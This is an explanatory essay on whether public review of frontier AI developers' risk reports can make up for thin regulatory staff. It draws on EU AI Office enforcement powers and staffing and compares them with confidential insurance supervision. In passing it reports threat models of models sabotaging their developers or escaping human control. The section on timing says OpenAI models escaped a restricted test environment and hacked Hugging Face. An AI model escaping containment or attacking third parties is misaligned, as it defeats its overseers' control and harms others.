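# Public scrutiny of AI risk reports as a substitute for thin regulatory capacity

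## Risk reports and the case for letting outsiders review them

A frontier AI developer is a company, such as Anthropic, Google, Meta or OpenAI, that builds general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability. A risk report is the developer's own written assessment of the catastrophic risks its models pose, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or sabotaging the work of the company that runs them. The report also gives the evidence for the assessment and describes the safeguards in place.

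A government that receives AI risk reports needs people who can judge their quality, but it may have very few. One proposed remedy is to publish the reports so that researchers, auditors and civil society groups can check them. Opponents point to insurance supervision, where public authorities review companies' risk assessments in confidence because the information needed to judge them is unsuitable for publication. Anyone designing a review of risk reports, or judging whether one was adequate, has to decide how much of each view to accept.

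### What a risk report contains

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company publishes a risk report every three to six months. The report covers all the company's publicly released models and any internal model that could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds than the models in earlier reports. For each threat model (a specific way in which an AI model might contribute to a catastrophe), the company describes what its models can do and tend to do, which safeguards it has applied, and how much risk remains. It then gives an overall rating and explains whether the benefits justify the risk. Anthropic also publishes a system card with each new model, but the card describes only that model, while the risk report covers the company's activities as a whole, including its security.

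Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report*, for example, describes the concern, in its section on automated research, that a model able to do the work of whole research teams could speed up technology enough to upset the balance of power between nations or leave humans unable to control what follows.

- Claim: Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's most capable model, is not at or very close to the point of fully automating research and development.
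- Evidence: Anthropic asked 16 of its technical staff whether, with three months of better tooling, the model would more likely than not be able to replace an entry-level researcher. None thought so. On an internal set of research tasks, however, the model scored 0.613. Anthropic had set 0.6 as the score below which it would rule out equivalence to an entry-level researcher, so this test no longer ruled it out.
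- Conclusion: the risk of catastrophe by this route is "very low".

Readers can already question much of this evidence. Sixteen people is a small sample, and all of them work for the company. The 0.6 line came from the judgement of the person who designed the tests. Both measurements concern an entry-level researcher, whereas the claim concerns the automation of everything researchers do. This difference helps Anthropic, because a model could match an entry-level researcher and still be far from automating all of that work. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, reviewed the section with the help of non-public material and did not think it adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic also revises its ratings. In August 2026 it raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment, meaning models that act on goals their developers did not intend, from "very low"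 to "low", as Axios (2026) reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*.

Risk reports differ from safety cases, though people often confuse the two. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The form comes from safety engineering. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) applies it to frontier AI, presenting the safety case as a diagram that a reader can trace from a top-level goal through subgoals to the evidence for each. The author of a safety case sets out to show that the system is safe enough, whereas a risk report may arrive at any risk rating. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), who wrote Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage, chose the name "risk report" because they did not want to suggest that they were arguing for a level of risk settled beforehand.

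A safety framework is a developer's published set of rules for assessing severe risks and deciding what safeguards they require. Several developers have published one voluntarily since 2023. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, most frameworks focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyberattacks and autonomous behaviour, but they differ in their risk thresholds, in how often the company tests its models and in what it promises to do when a model crosses a threshold. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria, observed that legislation now uses these documents as a point of reference. The Responsible Scaling Policy is a safety framework, and the February document is a risk report that Anthropic wrote under it. A company could follow its framework exactly and still reach a badly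 supported conclusion about risk, so checking for compliance is not enough to show that the report is sound.

### Why a self-assessment needs expert challenge

Expert challenge means informed questioning of a report's assumptions, evidence and conclusion, to which the author has to respond. A critical essay that the company is free to ignore does not qualify, even if it is correct and well informed.

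The first reason for outside review is conflict of interest, since a developer earns money from the models whose risks it rates. At Anthropic, internal specialists draft the report and collect comments from colleagues. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) cites a precedent from the energy industry. ExxonMobil's researchers modelled future global warming with 63 to 83 per cent accuracy, while the company told the public that such projections were speculative. The report does not attribute the same motives to AI companies, but it argues that those with a commercial stake in a technology should not be the only ones who see and control the evidence about its risks.

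Even honest authors would still be prone to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and credit evidence for what one already believes. A researcher asked to explain why a model is safe will look harder for reassuring results than for alarming ones, and colleagues who share the researcher's assumptions may not notice. Anthropic's August 2026 report included a review by one of the company's own Claude models. The Next Web noted in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that the review acknowledged its own conflict of interest.

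In *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research doubts that an independent group is obviously much better at reviewing risk reports than employees at the companies with stronger safety teams. Redwood does expect the best outside groups to have more expertise than most internal teams. It also argues that the public can criticise a company much more easily for turning away a named outside group than for its choice of members for an internal team that nobody outside has seen.

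### Where the policy idea came from

In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of frontier models. That month he asked three scholars, Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, to report on how the state should govern the technology. The approach takes its slogan, "trust but verify", from their report, published in June 2025. Developers know their own technology best, so policy should draw on their knowledge, and others should have the means to check their claims.

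In the California report, Bommasani and colleagues also make the argument from scarcity. They observe that citizens, journalists, academics and civil society groups are often the first to identify technological harms, "especially given limited governmental resources", and infer that policy should often prioritize public disclosure. But they think transparency is often insufficient without further means of verification, and that some information may be better disclosed only to a government agency or a certified auditor.

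California has since written the approach into law as SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. As Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Trust but Verify*, companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies have the power to verify the companies' claims. This differs from relying on the public to verify those claims because the state cannot.

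Redwood Research considered what AI companies should be transparent about and preferred risk reports to safety cases. It does not expect companies to write safety cases that hold up against the risks it worries about most, so it thinks most of the useful information will be in the general evidence. The safety case format also does harm, in its view, by making researchers act as advocates at a company that very likely would not stop if the case failed and that wants to look as good as possible. A risk report does not remove the pressure to play down concerns, but at least its stated purpose is to present the strongest arguments on both sides. Redwood adds that experts disagree widely about the risks, which makes shared evidence more valuable than one party's verdict. It would accept a risk report with no rating if the report contained all the significant information that bears on the risk.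 This is a demanding form of evidence transparency, which means publishing the evidence behind a conclusion in enough detail for readers to reach their own.

Redwood states a serious objection to asking developers only for evidence, which is that the burden of proof should lie on the developer. Evidence will be sparse, and the company can hide unwelcome findings or avoid looking for them. People would naturally infer from a thin file of evidence that nothing is wrong, whereas a company's failure to produce a requested safety case would suggest that it should pause. Redwood accepts that the burden lies on developers but expects the demand for safety cases to produce bad ones, and it doubts that "they failed to demonstrate safety" would move anyone to strong action. It proposes a compromise in which developers say openly when they can no longer argue convincingly for safety, and perhaps include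 a safety case in the risk report for others to criticise. How one judges this exchange depends largely on whether one expects a missing safety argument to alarm people as much as bad news would.

### The substitution argument

Neither source sets out the full argument that public scrutiny can substitute for the experts a regulator lacks. The argument's premises are as follows.

1. The regulator lacks the experts to review risk reports in depth.
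2. Such experts exist outside the regulator.
3. Publication gives them enough to work with.
4. They will do the work.
5. Someone with the power to act, in the company or the government, must answer what they find.

If all five hold, publishing the reports produces the expert challenge that the regulator cannot supply.

The first premise can be checked by counting staff, and the result will vary between authorities, such as the EU AI Office and California's. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) give some reason to take it seriously. They say the mix of technical competence, legal authority and information security that governments need here is new and will take time and talent to build. They also support the second premise, since they want independent specialists to advise governments in fields where officials lack expertise.

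The argument depends most on the third premise, which concerns the text of particular reports. Redaction, the removal of passages before publication, can therefore directly affect whether the premise holds. Anthropic calls a report "significantly redacted" if a reader of the public version could not meaningfully assess whether to agree with the company's conclusions. The company thus accepts in principle that a published report may not satisfy the third premise.

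As for the fourth, Bommasani and colleagues say that thousands of people are willing to evaluate AI risks, far more than any company employs or hires to do so. But they mostly mean testing models, and reading a long document closely is a different and less attractive job. Some people do it unprompted. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed the August 2026 report at length and said that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust had the authority to request an external review but had not done so.

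The fifth premise, that volunteers can get answers, is easy to overlook because it has nothing to do with expertise. Anthropic expects to spend some time on follow-up questions from the external reviewers it selects, but a volunteer who finds a mistake in the public text needs another way to get an answer.

### The argument from insurance supervision

An insurer assesses its own risks and capital needs in an Own Risk and Solvency Assessment (ORSA). It reports the ORSA in confidence to its supervisor, a public authority that continuously oversees individual firms and can require them to change. AI risk reports closely resemble ORSAs because both are self-assessments by the party that knows most and has most to lose. The counterargument to outside review is that the ORSA's confidentiality is essential.

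1. The material that decides whether a report's conclusion holds is confidential.
2. Only a reviewer with access and powers can obtain it.
3. Publication can replace neither the access nor the powers.

On this view, publishing risk reports does not ease the regulator's shortage of experts, because outsiders can comment only on the part of the assessment that the company was able to show them.

Anthropic may redact a risk report for reasons that include trade secrets, legal duties, personal privacy and the danger that someone could use the information to cause harm. In the public version of the February report, one appendix is only a heading and a note that the company has redacted it. Kolt and colleagues cite other industries in which regulators have special access. Aviation regulators may carry out sweeping inspections of new aircraft technology, and financial regulators have privileged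 access to new products. For AI, Kolt and colleagues would let only governments see the details of how a developer trains its models, but would share information on risks and safeguards more widely, with other participating developers and with specialists who can keep it secure. They admit that the line is hard to draw. A technique for making a model behave well is both a safeguard and part of how the developer built the product.

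A reviewer need not be a public authority to have confidential access, meaning the right or permission to see unpublished documents, data, staff or systems. A third-party evaluator is an organisation outside the developer that tests its models or reviews its claims. An embedded evaluator does so from inside the company, with continuing access to staff and systems. An independent verification organisation is an outside body that assesses AI risks or compliance and whose credentials a government checks. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is an outside assessment that drew on non-public information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all of which took part voluntarily. An evaluator in that position has access without a supervisor's powers, whereas the insurance argument treats the two as going together.

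A defender of the insurance view can agree that the regulator has too few experts and that there are plenty elsewhere. The dispute is over whether the published text is enough for outsiders to review a report, and the answer may depend on what the reviewer is trying to show. If an outsider finds that the stated evidence does not support the stated conclusion, the report is inadequate as published, regardless of what the company keeps in its files. Finding no such gap shows much less, because the evidence itself may be wrong or incomplete.

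### Three versions of the claim

"Public scrutiny can substitute for regulatory capacity" can mean at least three things, and they differ in what they imply for a regulator's budget.

Full substitution is the claim that outsiders working from published reports can do all the expert review a supervisor would have done. The regulator would still need officials to receive criticism and act on it, but not specialists to produce it. Partial substitution is the claim that outsiders can take over certain tasks, such as checking whether a report's evidence supports its conclusions, so the regulator needs only a small expert staff for the rest. If public scrutiny is only a complement, it improves the review, perhaps by catching what officials miss, but the regulator needs as many experts as before.

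The sources of the policy idea do not defend the first version. Bommasani and colleagues cite limited government resources as a reason for publication but also ask for further verification, so their position fits partial substitution or a complement. Redwood Research wants reports to be public, but it also wants outside groups with no conflict of interest to see the redacted passages, request more information and state publicly whether the redactions hide important evidence of risk. Ideally, it says, such a group would write the report itself, working inside the company with an employee's level of access.

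The versions also require different evidence. Full substitution would require a record showing that reviewers with confidential access seldom found anything important that public readers had missed. Partial substitution would only require identifying kinds of error that public readers catch reliably and that the regulator can then safely stop looking for.

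## Checking how much review a regulator can do

The argument for substituting public scrutiny starts from the premise that the regulator has too few experts. News coverage usually supports this with a single staff number, which is a poor guide because it doesn't show whether the authority has the right to see a company's documents or employs anyone able to judge them. Publishing risk reports would help an authority that lacks access differently from one that lacks expertise, so anyone testing the premise should ask five separate questions.

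1. Headcount: how many people spend most of their time on the severe risks of frontier models?
2. Technical expertise: how many of them could tell whether a test of a dangerous capability shows what the developer takes it to show?
3. Legal right to information: which documents, data and models can the authority demand, and what does a refusal cost the company?
4. Time before release: how long does the authority have with the material before the model reaches customers?
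5. Power to act: what can the authority make the company do if it finds a conclusion unsupported?

Outsiders can find most of a regulator's rights and powers in statutes, and can often get its headcount through a parliamentary question. Expertise is the hardest to check from outside, because a job title such as "policy officer" is little evidence of whether its holder has ever tested a model. Past employers and published evaluations are better evidence.

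### Counting staff at the EU AI Office

The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU's AI Act against companies that provide general-purpose models. At the end of July 2026 it had 145 staff in six teams, with 38 people in the AI safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance, according to a Commission official quoted by Soares (2026) in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, had already told Parliament in a written reply that the Office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in the safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

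Other counts differ slightly. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives 36, and tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, a Croatian article based on Politico's reporting, gives 37. The latest figure is "about 40", from a New York Times article of 27 September that Uuk (2026) summarises in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. The difference between 36 and 40 does not affect the argument.

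Larger mistakes come from comparing numbers that count different people. The total of 145 includes a unit for excellence in AI and robotics, and the European Commission lists administrative assistants and economists among the Office's staff. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit, told Soares that about 35 people work on enforcement, which could refer to either the safety team or the compliance team. Together the two teams have 72 people, but many of the compliance team's duties probably have little to do with catastrophic risk.

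The number 38 also refers to two separate groups. The safety team already has 38 people, and AP reported that the EU was expanding the Office by another 38. According to Soares, the Commission had only proposed the additional posts, which depend on the 2027 budget.

The target of 160 staff causes similar confusion. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) attributes it to a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which recommended at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models. By that standard, the safety team has about a quarter of the people it needs. But Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* (2025) raised the concern that even 160 staff in the whole Office might be too few. A reader who compared the target for model supervision with the whole Office's staff of 145 would wrongly conclude that the Office is nearly at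 full strength.

Before enforcement began, researchers and civil society groups sent the Commission an open letter calling on it to make full use of its powers over the most capable models. CERNAI reports that the signatories include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Touzet, whose organisation was among those behind the letter, argues that because the Office has a small staff, it should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models.

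### Expertise and the difficulty of hiring it

In her reply to Parliament, Virkkunen said that most of the safety unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. A security engineer can judge whether a company protects its models against theft, but may be no better than a lawyer at judging whether a model could help someone grow a pathogen.

The Office took a long time to fill its senior scientific and safety posts. It had no head of AI safety from its creation in June 2024 until the appointment of Matthieu Delescluse, which Bertuzzi (2025) reported in December 2025. Delescluse has a doctorate in neuroscience and long experience of EU telecommunications policy but, according to tportal, no direct experience in AI safety. The Office still had no lead scientific adviser then. On 31 July 2026, the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new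 transparency requirements* announced that the Office had appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist who works on the verification and control of AI systems, to that post.

Pay is one cause of the delay. In *EU blir världens AI-polis*, the Swedish business site Dagens PS blames slow recruitment largely on rigid EU salary scales that cannot compete with what AI companies offer. Other public bodies also compete for the same people. Transformer found that at least two members of the AI Office moved to Britain's institute in 2025. That institute started with £100 million, compared with €46.5 million for the AI Office, and was free from much of the usual civil service procedure. More money for posts would therefore help only partly if the salary scales stayed the same.

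The Office can also draw on the AI Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The European Parliament's *Enforcement of the AI Act* (2026) describes the panel as a way to centralise expertise for the Office and for national authorities that ask for it. ERA Portal Austria's *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement* (2026) reports that the Commission has appointed 60 people for two-year terms, with experience in areas such as frontier AI and technical auditing. Panel members can formally warn the Office about a systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models, and the Office can appoint them to evaluate a model. They are advisers rather than staff, so adding 60 to 38 would overstate the Office's capacity. But the panel matters to the substitution argument because it shows that a regulator short of experts can bring in outsiders without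 publishing anything.

### What the AI Office can demand and order

The Office's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. If it doubted the claim about automated research in Anthropic's February risk report, it would probably begin by talking to the company. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, from the European Commission, calls technical compliance dialogues "a first tool of choice" and reserves the formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. Christoph explains that those powers escalate.

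- Under Article 91 the Office can require documents and information, such as the test results behind the company's claim.
- If the information is insufficient, or the scientific panel has raised a formal alert, Article 92 lets the Office evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access to the model, including its source code.
- Under Article 93 it can require the company to comply with its obligations or reduce the risk and, in the extreme case, to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. If a company offers commitments instead, the Commission can make them binding.
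- Under Article 101 the Commission can fine the company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3 per cent would exceed €9 billion.

The text of Article 101 as adopted in 2024 supports a maximum penalty of 3 per cent of turnover for withholding information. Mondaq and tportal also give 3 per cent, but Christoph gives 1 per cent.

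These rights are strong on paper, but they give the Office less control over timing. Companies must tell the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, so the Office can start asking questions early. However, none of the listed powers requires a company to delay release until the Office has finished reading. The Act also generally exempts testing before release, according to the New York Times article that Uuk summarises. When OpenAI models escaped a restricted test environment in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the exemption left it unclear whether the Office could act.

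A power to fine also doesn't guarantee a quick result. Christoph's precedent is the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months of the law's main duties taking effect, and later against other platforms, but none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year. In that time, an AI developer might have replaced the model under investigation. The team that handled those cases also had more staff than the AI Office, and years of experience in competition law.

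### The first information requests

Within a month, the Office had used Article 91 to request information from AI companies. Borak (2026) reported the requests on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, so Mondaq's date of 29 August is probably wrong. According to Mondaq, one set of requests, about training data summaries and compliance with copyright law, went to more than 30 companies that had not published those summaries or taken part in informal dialogues.

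A separate set of requests about safety went to developers of some of the most advanced models, which the Commission has not named. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), relaying a Euractiv report, describes what the Office asked.

- How do the companies protect their models from theft, whether by people or by other AI systems?
- What access do they give external evaluators?
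- What do they do about the evaluators' safety recommendations?
- How do they monitor the use of a model after its release?

Virkkunen explained that some developers received no request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them.

The questions about evaluators suit an office with few specialists, because an official can find out whether a company acted on a recommendation without repeating the tests that led to it. But the answer will not show whether the evaluator tested the right things, and a company that chose an undemanding evaluator could answer every question well. Outside readers cannot make up for this weakness by checking the replies, because companies send them only to the Commission.

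### California, Washington and London

California's law requires companies to report to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which mainly handles disaster response. Cal OES's page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* lists what the office receives in confidence: reports of critical safety incidents, and summaries of companies' assessments of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models. Companies submit the summaries every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. The page doesn't give the staffing or budget for this work, so it doesn't show whether the office can review the summaries in depth.

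The more basic limit is that Cal OES receives only a summary. A specialist who suspected that an assessment relied on a weak test would need to see the test, and the duty to send a summary does not cover it. Cal OES also does not impose the penalties, because under the statute only the state's Attorney General can take a company to court. Hiring ten experts at Cal OES would not change either fact. California has one advantage over Brussels because it receives information about models that companies use internally, including unreleased ones.

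The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is a federal body that tests AI models, mainly for national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. It works through voluntary agreements with developers, and in May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to its existing partners, Anthropic and OpenAI (Hatheway, 2026, *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*).

About a month later, CAISI was in disarray, according to Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, an essay by a former White House official who has criticised the administration's handling of AI risk. Senior officials had dismissed CAISI's new head, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, within days of hiring him. The remaining staff had reportedly been under a stop-work order for much of the crisis over Anthropic's Mythos model and could not even communicate with other agencies, none of which a headcount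 would have shown.

The same essay describes a government able to stop a release but without the expertise to judge whether it should. The administration had revoked public access to one Anthropic model and had asked OpenAI to limit one of its models to a small group of companies. Yet the author writes that nobody knew what a company had to do to satisfy the government, and that nobody he knew in the administration had any experience of frontier AI. This is one critic's account of a single month.

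Britain's AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, has experts but cannot order a company to do anything. In less than three months it hired people with more than 50 years of combined experience at frontier companies, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*. But it has no statutory right of access, so what its experts see depends on what each developer agrees to show them.

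Early in 2025 Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, said the institute had over 150 staff and concluded that Britain had five times the EU's capacity for AI oversight. He reached that ratio by comparing everyone at the institute with only the 30 or so people at the AI Office who were then implementing the AI Act. The ratio between the two bodies' total staff was less than two to one. The institute also has no supervisory role, so "oversight" overstates what it does.

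### An insurance supervisor for comparison

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises British banks and insurers, has well over a thousand staff and about as many firms to oversee. That is very roughly one employee per firm, although many are small credit unions and a large insurer gets far more attention. Soares and tportal together name ten AI companies within reach of the AI Office's rules. Thirty-eight people for ten companies is almost four each, so on this measure the AI Office looks better staffed than the PRA.

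The measure is misleading because it ignores the expertise and legal powers that staff can draw on. The PRA can recruit actuaries, who calculate insurance risks and belong to an old profession with examinations and accepted methods. No comparable profession certifies that someone can judge whether a model would sabotage its developer's work. A fairer comparison would be between the number of PRA actuaries who work on insurers and the number of people in the AI safety unit who can assess dangerous capabilities, but neither number can be worked out from the organisations' staff totals. The PRA also has the legal power to obtain an insurer's documents and require it to hold more capital.

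| Authority | Headcount | Technical expertise | Right to information | Time before release | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | 38 in the safety team, July 2026 | Mostly technical staff, strong in cybersecurity, plus a panel of 60 advisers | Can demand documents and access to models | Early notice, but release need not wait for review | Can order safeguards or withdrawal, and fine |
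| Cal OES | No figure on its page for the law | No information on its page for the law | Incident reports and summaries of internal-use risk assessments | Summaries follow a schedule, not releases | The Attorney General seeks penalties |
| US CAISI | No reliable count; staff reportedly under a stop-work order in mid-2026 | Lost its new head, a former employee of two frontier developers | Voluntary agreements | Whatever the developer agrees to | None of its own |
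| UK AI Security Institute | Over 150 in early 2025 | Early hires from frontier companies | Voluntary agreements | Whatever the developer agrees to | None |
| UK PRA (insurance and banking) | Very roughly one employee per firm | Actuaries and other financial specialists | Can demand documents | Continuous supervision, with no comparable release date | Can require more capital |

### Which shortages publication could relieve

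Publication is most useful when an authority, like the EU AI Office, has the right to see everything but too few staff to read it. Outsiders can read the sections that staff have no time for. Staff must then spend time on the outsiders' comments, so the Office gains only if checking a criticism is quicker than finding the fault, which it often is. For example, once a critic has pointed out that Anthropic's model scored above the company's own cut-off on a test, an official can confirm it in minutes.

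Outsiders may also know things that the staff do not. Sources disagree about how many such people there are. The California policy report refers to thousands willing to evaluate AI risks. Hatheway, however, writes that most researchers capable of evaluating frontier systems work for the companies that build them, and Christoph considers qualified independent evaluators even scarcer than the AI Office's own staff. Both views can be right, because reviewing much of a risk report requires knowledge from fields other than AI. A statistician can criticise a survey of 16 employees, and a virologist can criticise a test of laboratory skills. Publication can reach such experts even if they would never move to Brussels for an official's salary.

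An authority's lack of access is harder to make up for. Cal OES would learn more from a full risk report, even a redacted one, than it does from a summary. The UK institute would gain less because it can already negotiate to see unpublished material. Publication would not entitle either authority to ask for further documents.

Publication allows more time for review before release only if the company publishes the report early enough for people to read it and respond. A report published on the day of release, or months later in a regular reporting cycle, can at best improve the next decision. Publication also cannot give a regulator legal powers, although public criticism may be the only pressure that a regulator without them can apply.

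The American case suggests that public scrutiny is harder for a government to halt, an advantage that has little to do with the number of reviewers. A government can order its own experts to stop work, but it can't order a university laboratory in another country to do so. Outsiders could still have criticized published reports while CAISI's staff were idle.

### Whether outside help could discourage hiring

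The EU's experience so far does not show budget committees refusing new posts because volunteers find errors for free, though they have an obvious reason to. The Commission appointed its panel of 60 outside experts by early June 2026 and was still asking for 38 more staff at the end of July. Outsiders have also pressed for a larger office, and Voss wanted more than 200 people on the AI Act alone. The 2027 budget will be a better test, since the Commission can easily ask for posts.

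The danger is still real, because the harm would be hard to notice. An authority needs its own experts to recognise a good criticism, know which document to request next and judge the company's answer. If it lets them go, it also can no longer tell whether outsiders are still reviewing reports. Volunteers can lose interest without telling anyone, and a report that attracts no criticism may be sound or may not have been read.

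As a safeguard, the authority's own staff can review a random sample of the sections that outsiders have already examined and record what the outsiders missed. Several rounds of these records would provide the evidence needed to justify letting outsiders replace part of the staff's review. Until the authority has that evidence, its hiring plans should allow for the possibility that volunteers may not turn up.

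## How insurance supervisors review confidential risk assessments

Insurance supervisors in Europe and the United States have reviewed companies' own risk assessments in confidence for about ten years. In the European Union, the main law is *Directive 2009/138/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2009), which the industry calls Solvency II. National authorities apply it, and the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA) issues guidelines to keep their methods consistent. In the United States, the states supervise insurers. Their chief regulators belong to the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which writes model laws for the states to enact.

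Under Article 36 of Solvency II, supervisors assess the risks an insurer faces and how well the insurer can assess them itself. An insurer with plenty of capital can therefore get a poor review if it reached its figures carelessly. A full review usually starts with the filing and moves through desk analysis, questions, meetings and inspection to required changes, though neither the European nor the American rules fix one sequence for every case.

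In this invented example, an insurer covers houses against storms and floods. It reports a one-in-200-year loss of €600 million, meaning that it estimates a 0.5 per cent chance of losing more than that in any given year. It expects to recover €350 million of the €600 million from reinsurance, which is insurance that an insurer buys for itself. The remaining €250 million would come out of its capital of €400 million, so it reports a surplus of €150 million.

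### Filing the assessment

Under Article 45 of the European Union's directive, an insurer's ORSA must cover the capital it needs for its particular risks, its continuous compliance with the legal capital requirements, and how far its risks differ from the assumptions behind the standard requirement. The insurer must send the results to its supervisor, and it must repeat the assessment without delay if its risks change significantly.

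EIOPA's *Guidelines on own risk and solvency assessment* set a minimum of one assessment a year. The insurer keeps a written policy for the assessment, a record of each one, an internal report and a report for the supervisor. Its board has to help steer the assessment and challenge the results. In principle, then, the board has already questioned the results before the supervisor receives the report, and the record should show whether it did.

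The American version, the NAIC's *Risk Management and Own Risk and Solvency Assessment Model Act* (2012), requires the insurer to file a high-level summary and keep the supporting documents ready for the state's insurance commissioner. Insurers with less than $500 million in annual premiums are exempt if their group has less than $1 billion, although the commissioner can still demand an ORSA from a small insurer in trouble. The chief risk officer or another responsible executive signs the summary to attest that the insurer applies the process it describes and that the board or its committee has received a copy, but does not attest that the summary's figures are correct.

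The NAIC's *ORSA Guidance Manual* (2022) explains how to prepare the summary. The papers for the NAIC's *Joint Meeting of the Group Solvency Issues (E) Working Group* (2026) include a draft of the next edition, which organises the summary around a few core questions. The insurer states its main risks and how it manages them, how large those risks are in normal and stressed conditions, and which controls limit them. It then compares the capital it needs, now and over the period of its business plan, with the capital it has.

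### Desk review and comparison with other insurers

Supervisors read only some ORSAs in depth. EIOPA's *Guidelines on supervisory review process* call for at least a high-level assessment when regular reports arrive. Staff put each insurer into one of four impact classes, based on how badly its failure would hurt policyholders and the market, and one of four risk classes, based on how well it could withstand its risks. They use the classes to plan how often and how closely to examine the company. Specialists spend their time on large or fragile insurers, so a small, sound one may get little review beyond the initial assessment.

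Specialists do a detailed desk review of the insurers they select. Under Article 34 of the European Union's Solvency II directive, a supervisor can develop its own quantitative tools and require the insurer to run tests with them. For example, an actuary at the authority might have the insurer recalculate its loss for a winter in which a severe storm and a river flood happen together.

The supervisor also compares insurers, which it can do because they all file with it. Under the review guidelines, it should take account of market-wide analyses and treat insurers consistently. Suppose several competitors that insure houses in the same river valleys expect their reinsurers to pay very little for flood damage, while the invented insurer expects full payment. The difference gives the actuary a reason to ask about reinsurance first, though the insurer may have negotiated a better contract.

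Supervisors cannot easily compare these assessments, because the "own" in ORSA means that each insurer chooses its methods. American regulators proposed in 2026 that insurers show how much capital they allocate to each major risk. The American Council of Life Insurers objected, in a letter included in the NAIC's meeting papers, that a standard presentation could hide how a company manages its risks. It argued that many life insurers plan capital for the whole enterprise and would have to invent an allocation just for the report. The objection is self-interested but reasonable. A supervisor who wants comparable figures has to get some of them from other, more standardised returns.

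The supervisor also uses public sources. EIOPA lists research papers, press reports and information from consumer bodies among the inputs for the review. Outsiders can therefore tell the supervisor about something it has missed, even under the model that opponents of public scrutiny cite as confidential.

### Questions, meetings and inspection

In the example, the actuary's first written question is which kinds of damage the reinsurance contract covers. The insurer replies that it covers "natural catastrophes". A member of the public could do little more with that answer, but Article 35 of the European Union's directive entitles supervisors to information about an insurer's contracts with third parties and to information from outside experts such as auditors and actuaries. The supervisor asks for the contract and finds a clause excluding river floods. The insurer had expected to recover €350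 million, including €200 million for flood damage.

| € million | As the insurer reported | After the supervisor read the contract |
|---|---|---|
| One-in-200-year loss | 600 | 600 |
| Reinsurance recovery | 350 | 150 |
| Loss left for the insurer | 250 | 450 |
| Capital | 400 | 400 |
| Result | Surplus of 150 | Shortfall of 50 |

The supervisor then needs to find out how the mistake happened. EIOPA expects its staff to keep in contact with the insurer throughout the review, and meetings with the risk managers and the board are the natural place to ask. The risk managers explain that they worked from a broker's one-page description of the contract. The directors say they discussed the size of the loss at length but took the recovery for granted.

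The insurer's own actuaries should have caught this earlier, since Article 48 of the European Union's directive requires the actuarial function to give an opinion on whether the reinsurance is adequate. The supervisor can ask for that opinion and find out whether its author had read the contract. If the author had not, the insurer has a weakness in its controls, and other figures may be wrong for the same reason.

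An inspection at the insurer's offices can settle that. The inspectors might check a sample of other contracts against the figures in the model and look for side letters, separate agreements that change what a contract means. Supervisors can also inspect firms to which the insurer has outsourced work. Under the EIOPA guidelines, the supervisor ends an inspection by sending written conclusions to the people who run the insurer and giving them time to respond. If the supervisor has made a mistake, the insurer can then correct it, for instance by producing an amendment that restored the flood cover.

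### Required changes and the following year

If no such amendment exists, the supervisor can require the insurer to fix the problem. The insurer could raise €50 million in capital, buy flood cover that would pay at least €50 million of the excluded loss, or insure fewer houses near rivers. The supervisor sets out the required measures in writing, usually with a deadline, and monitors whether the insurer carries them out.

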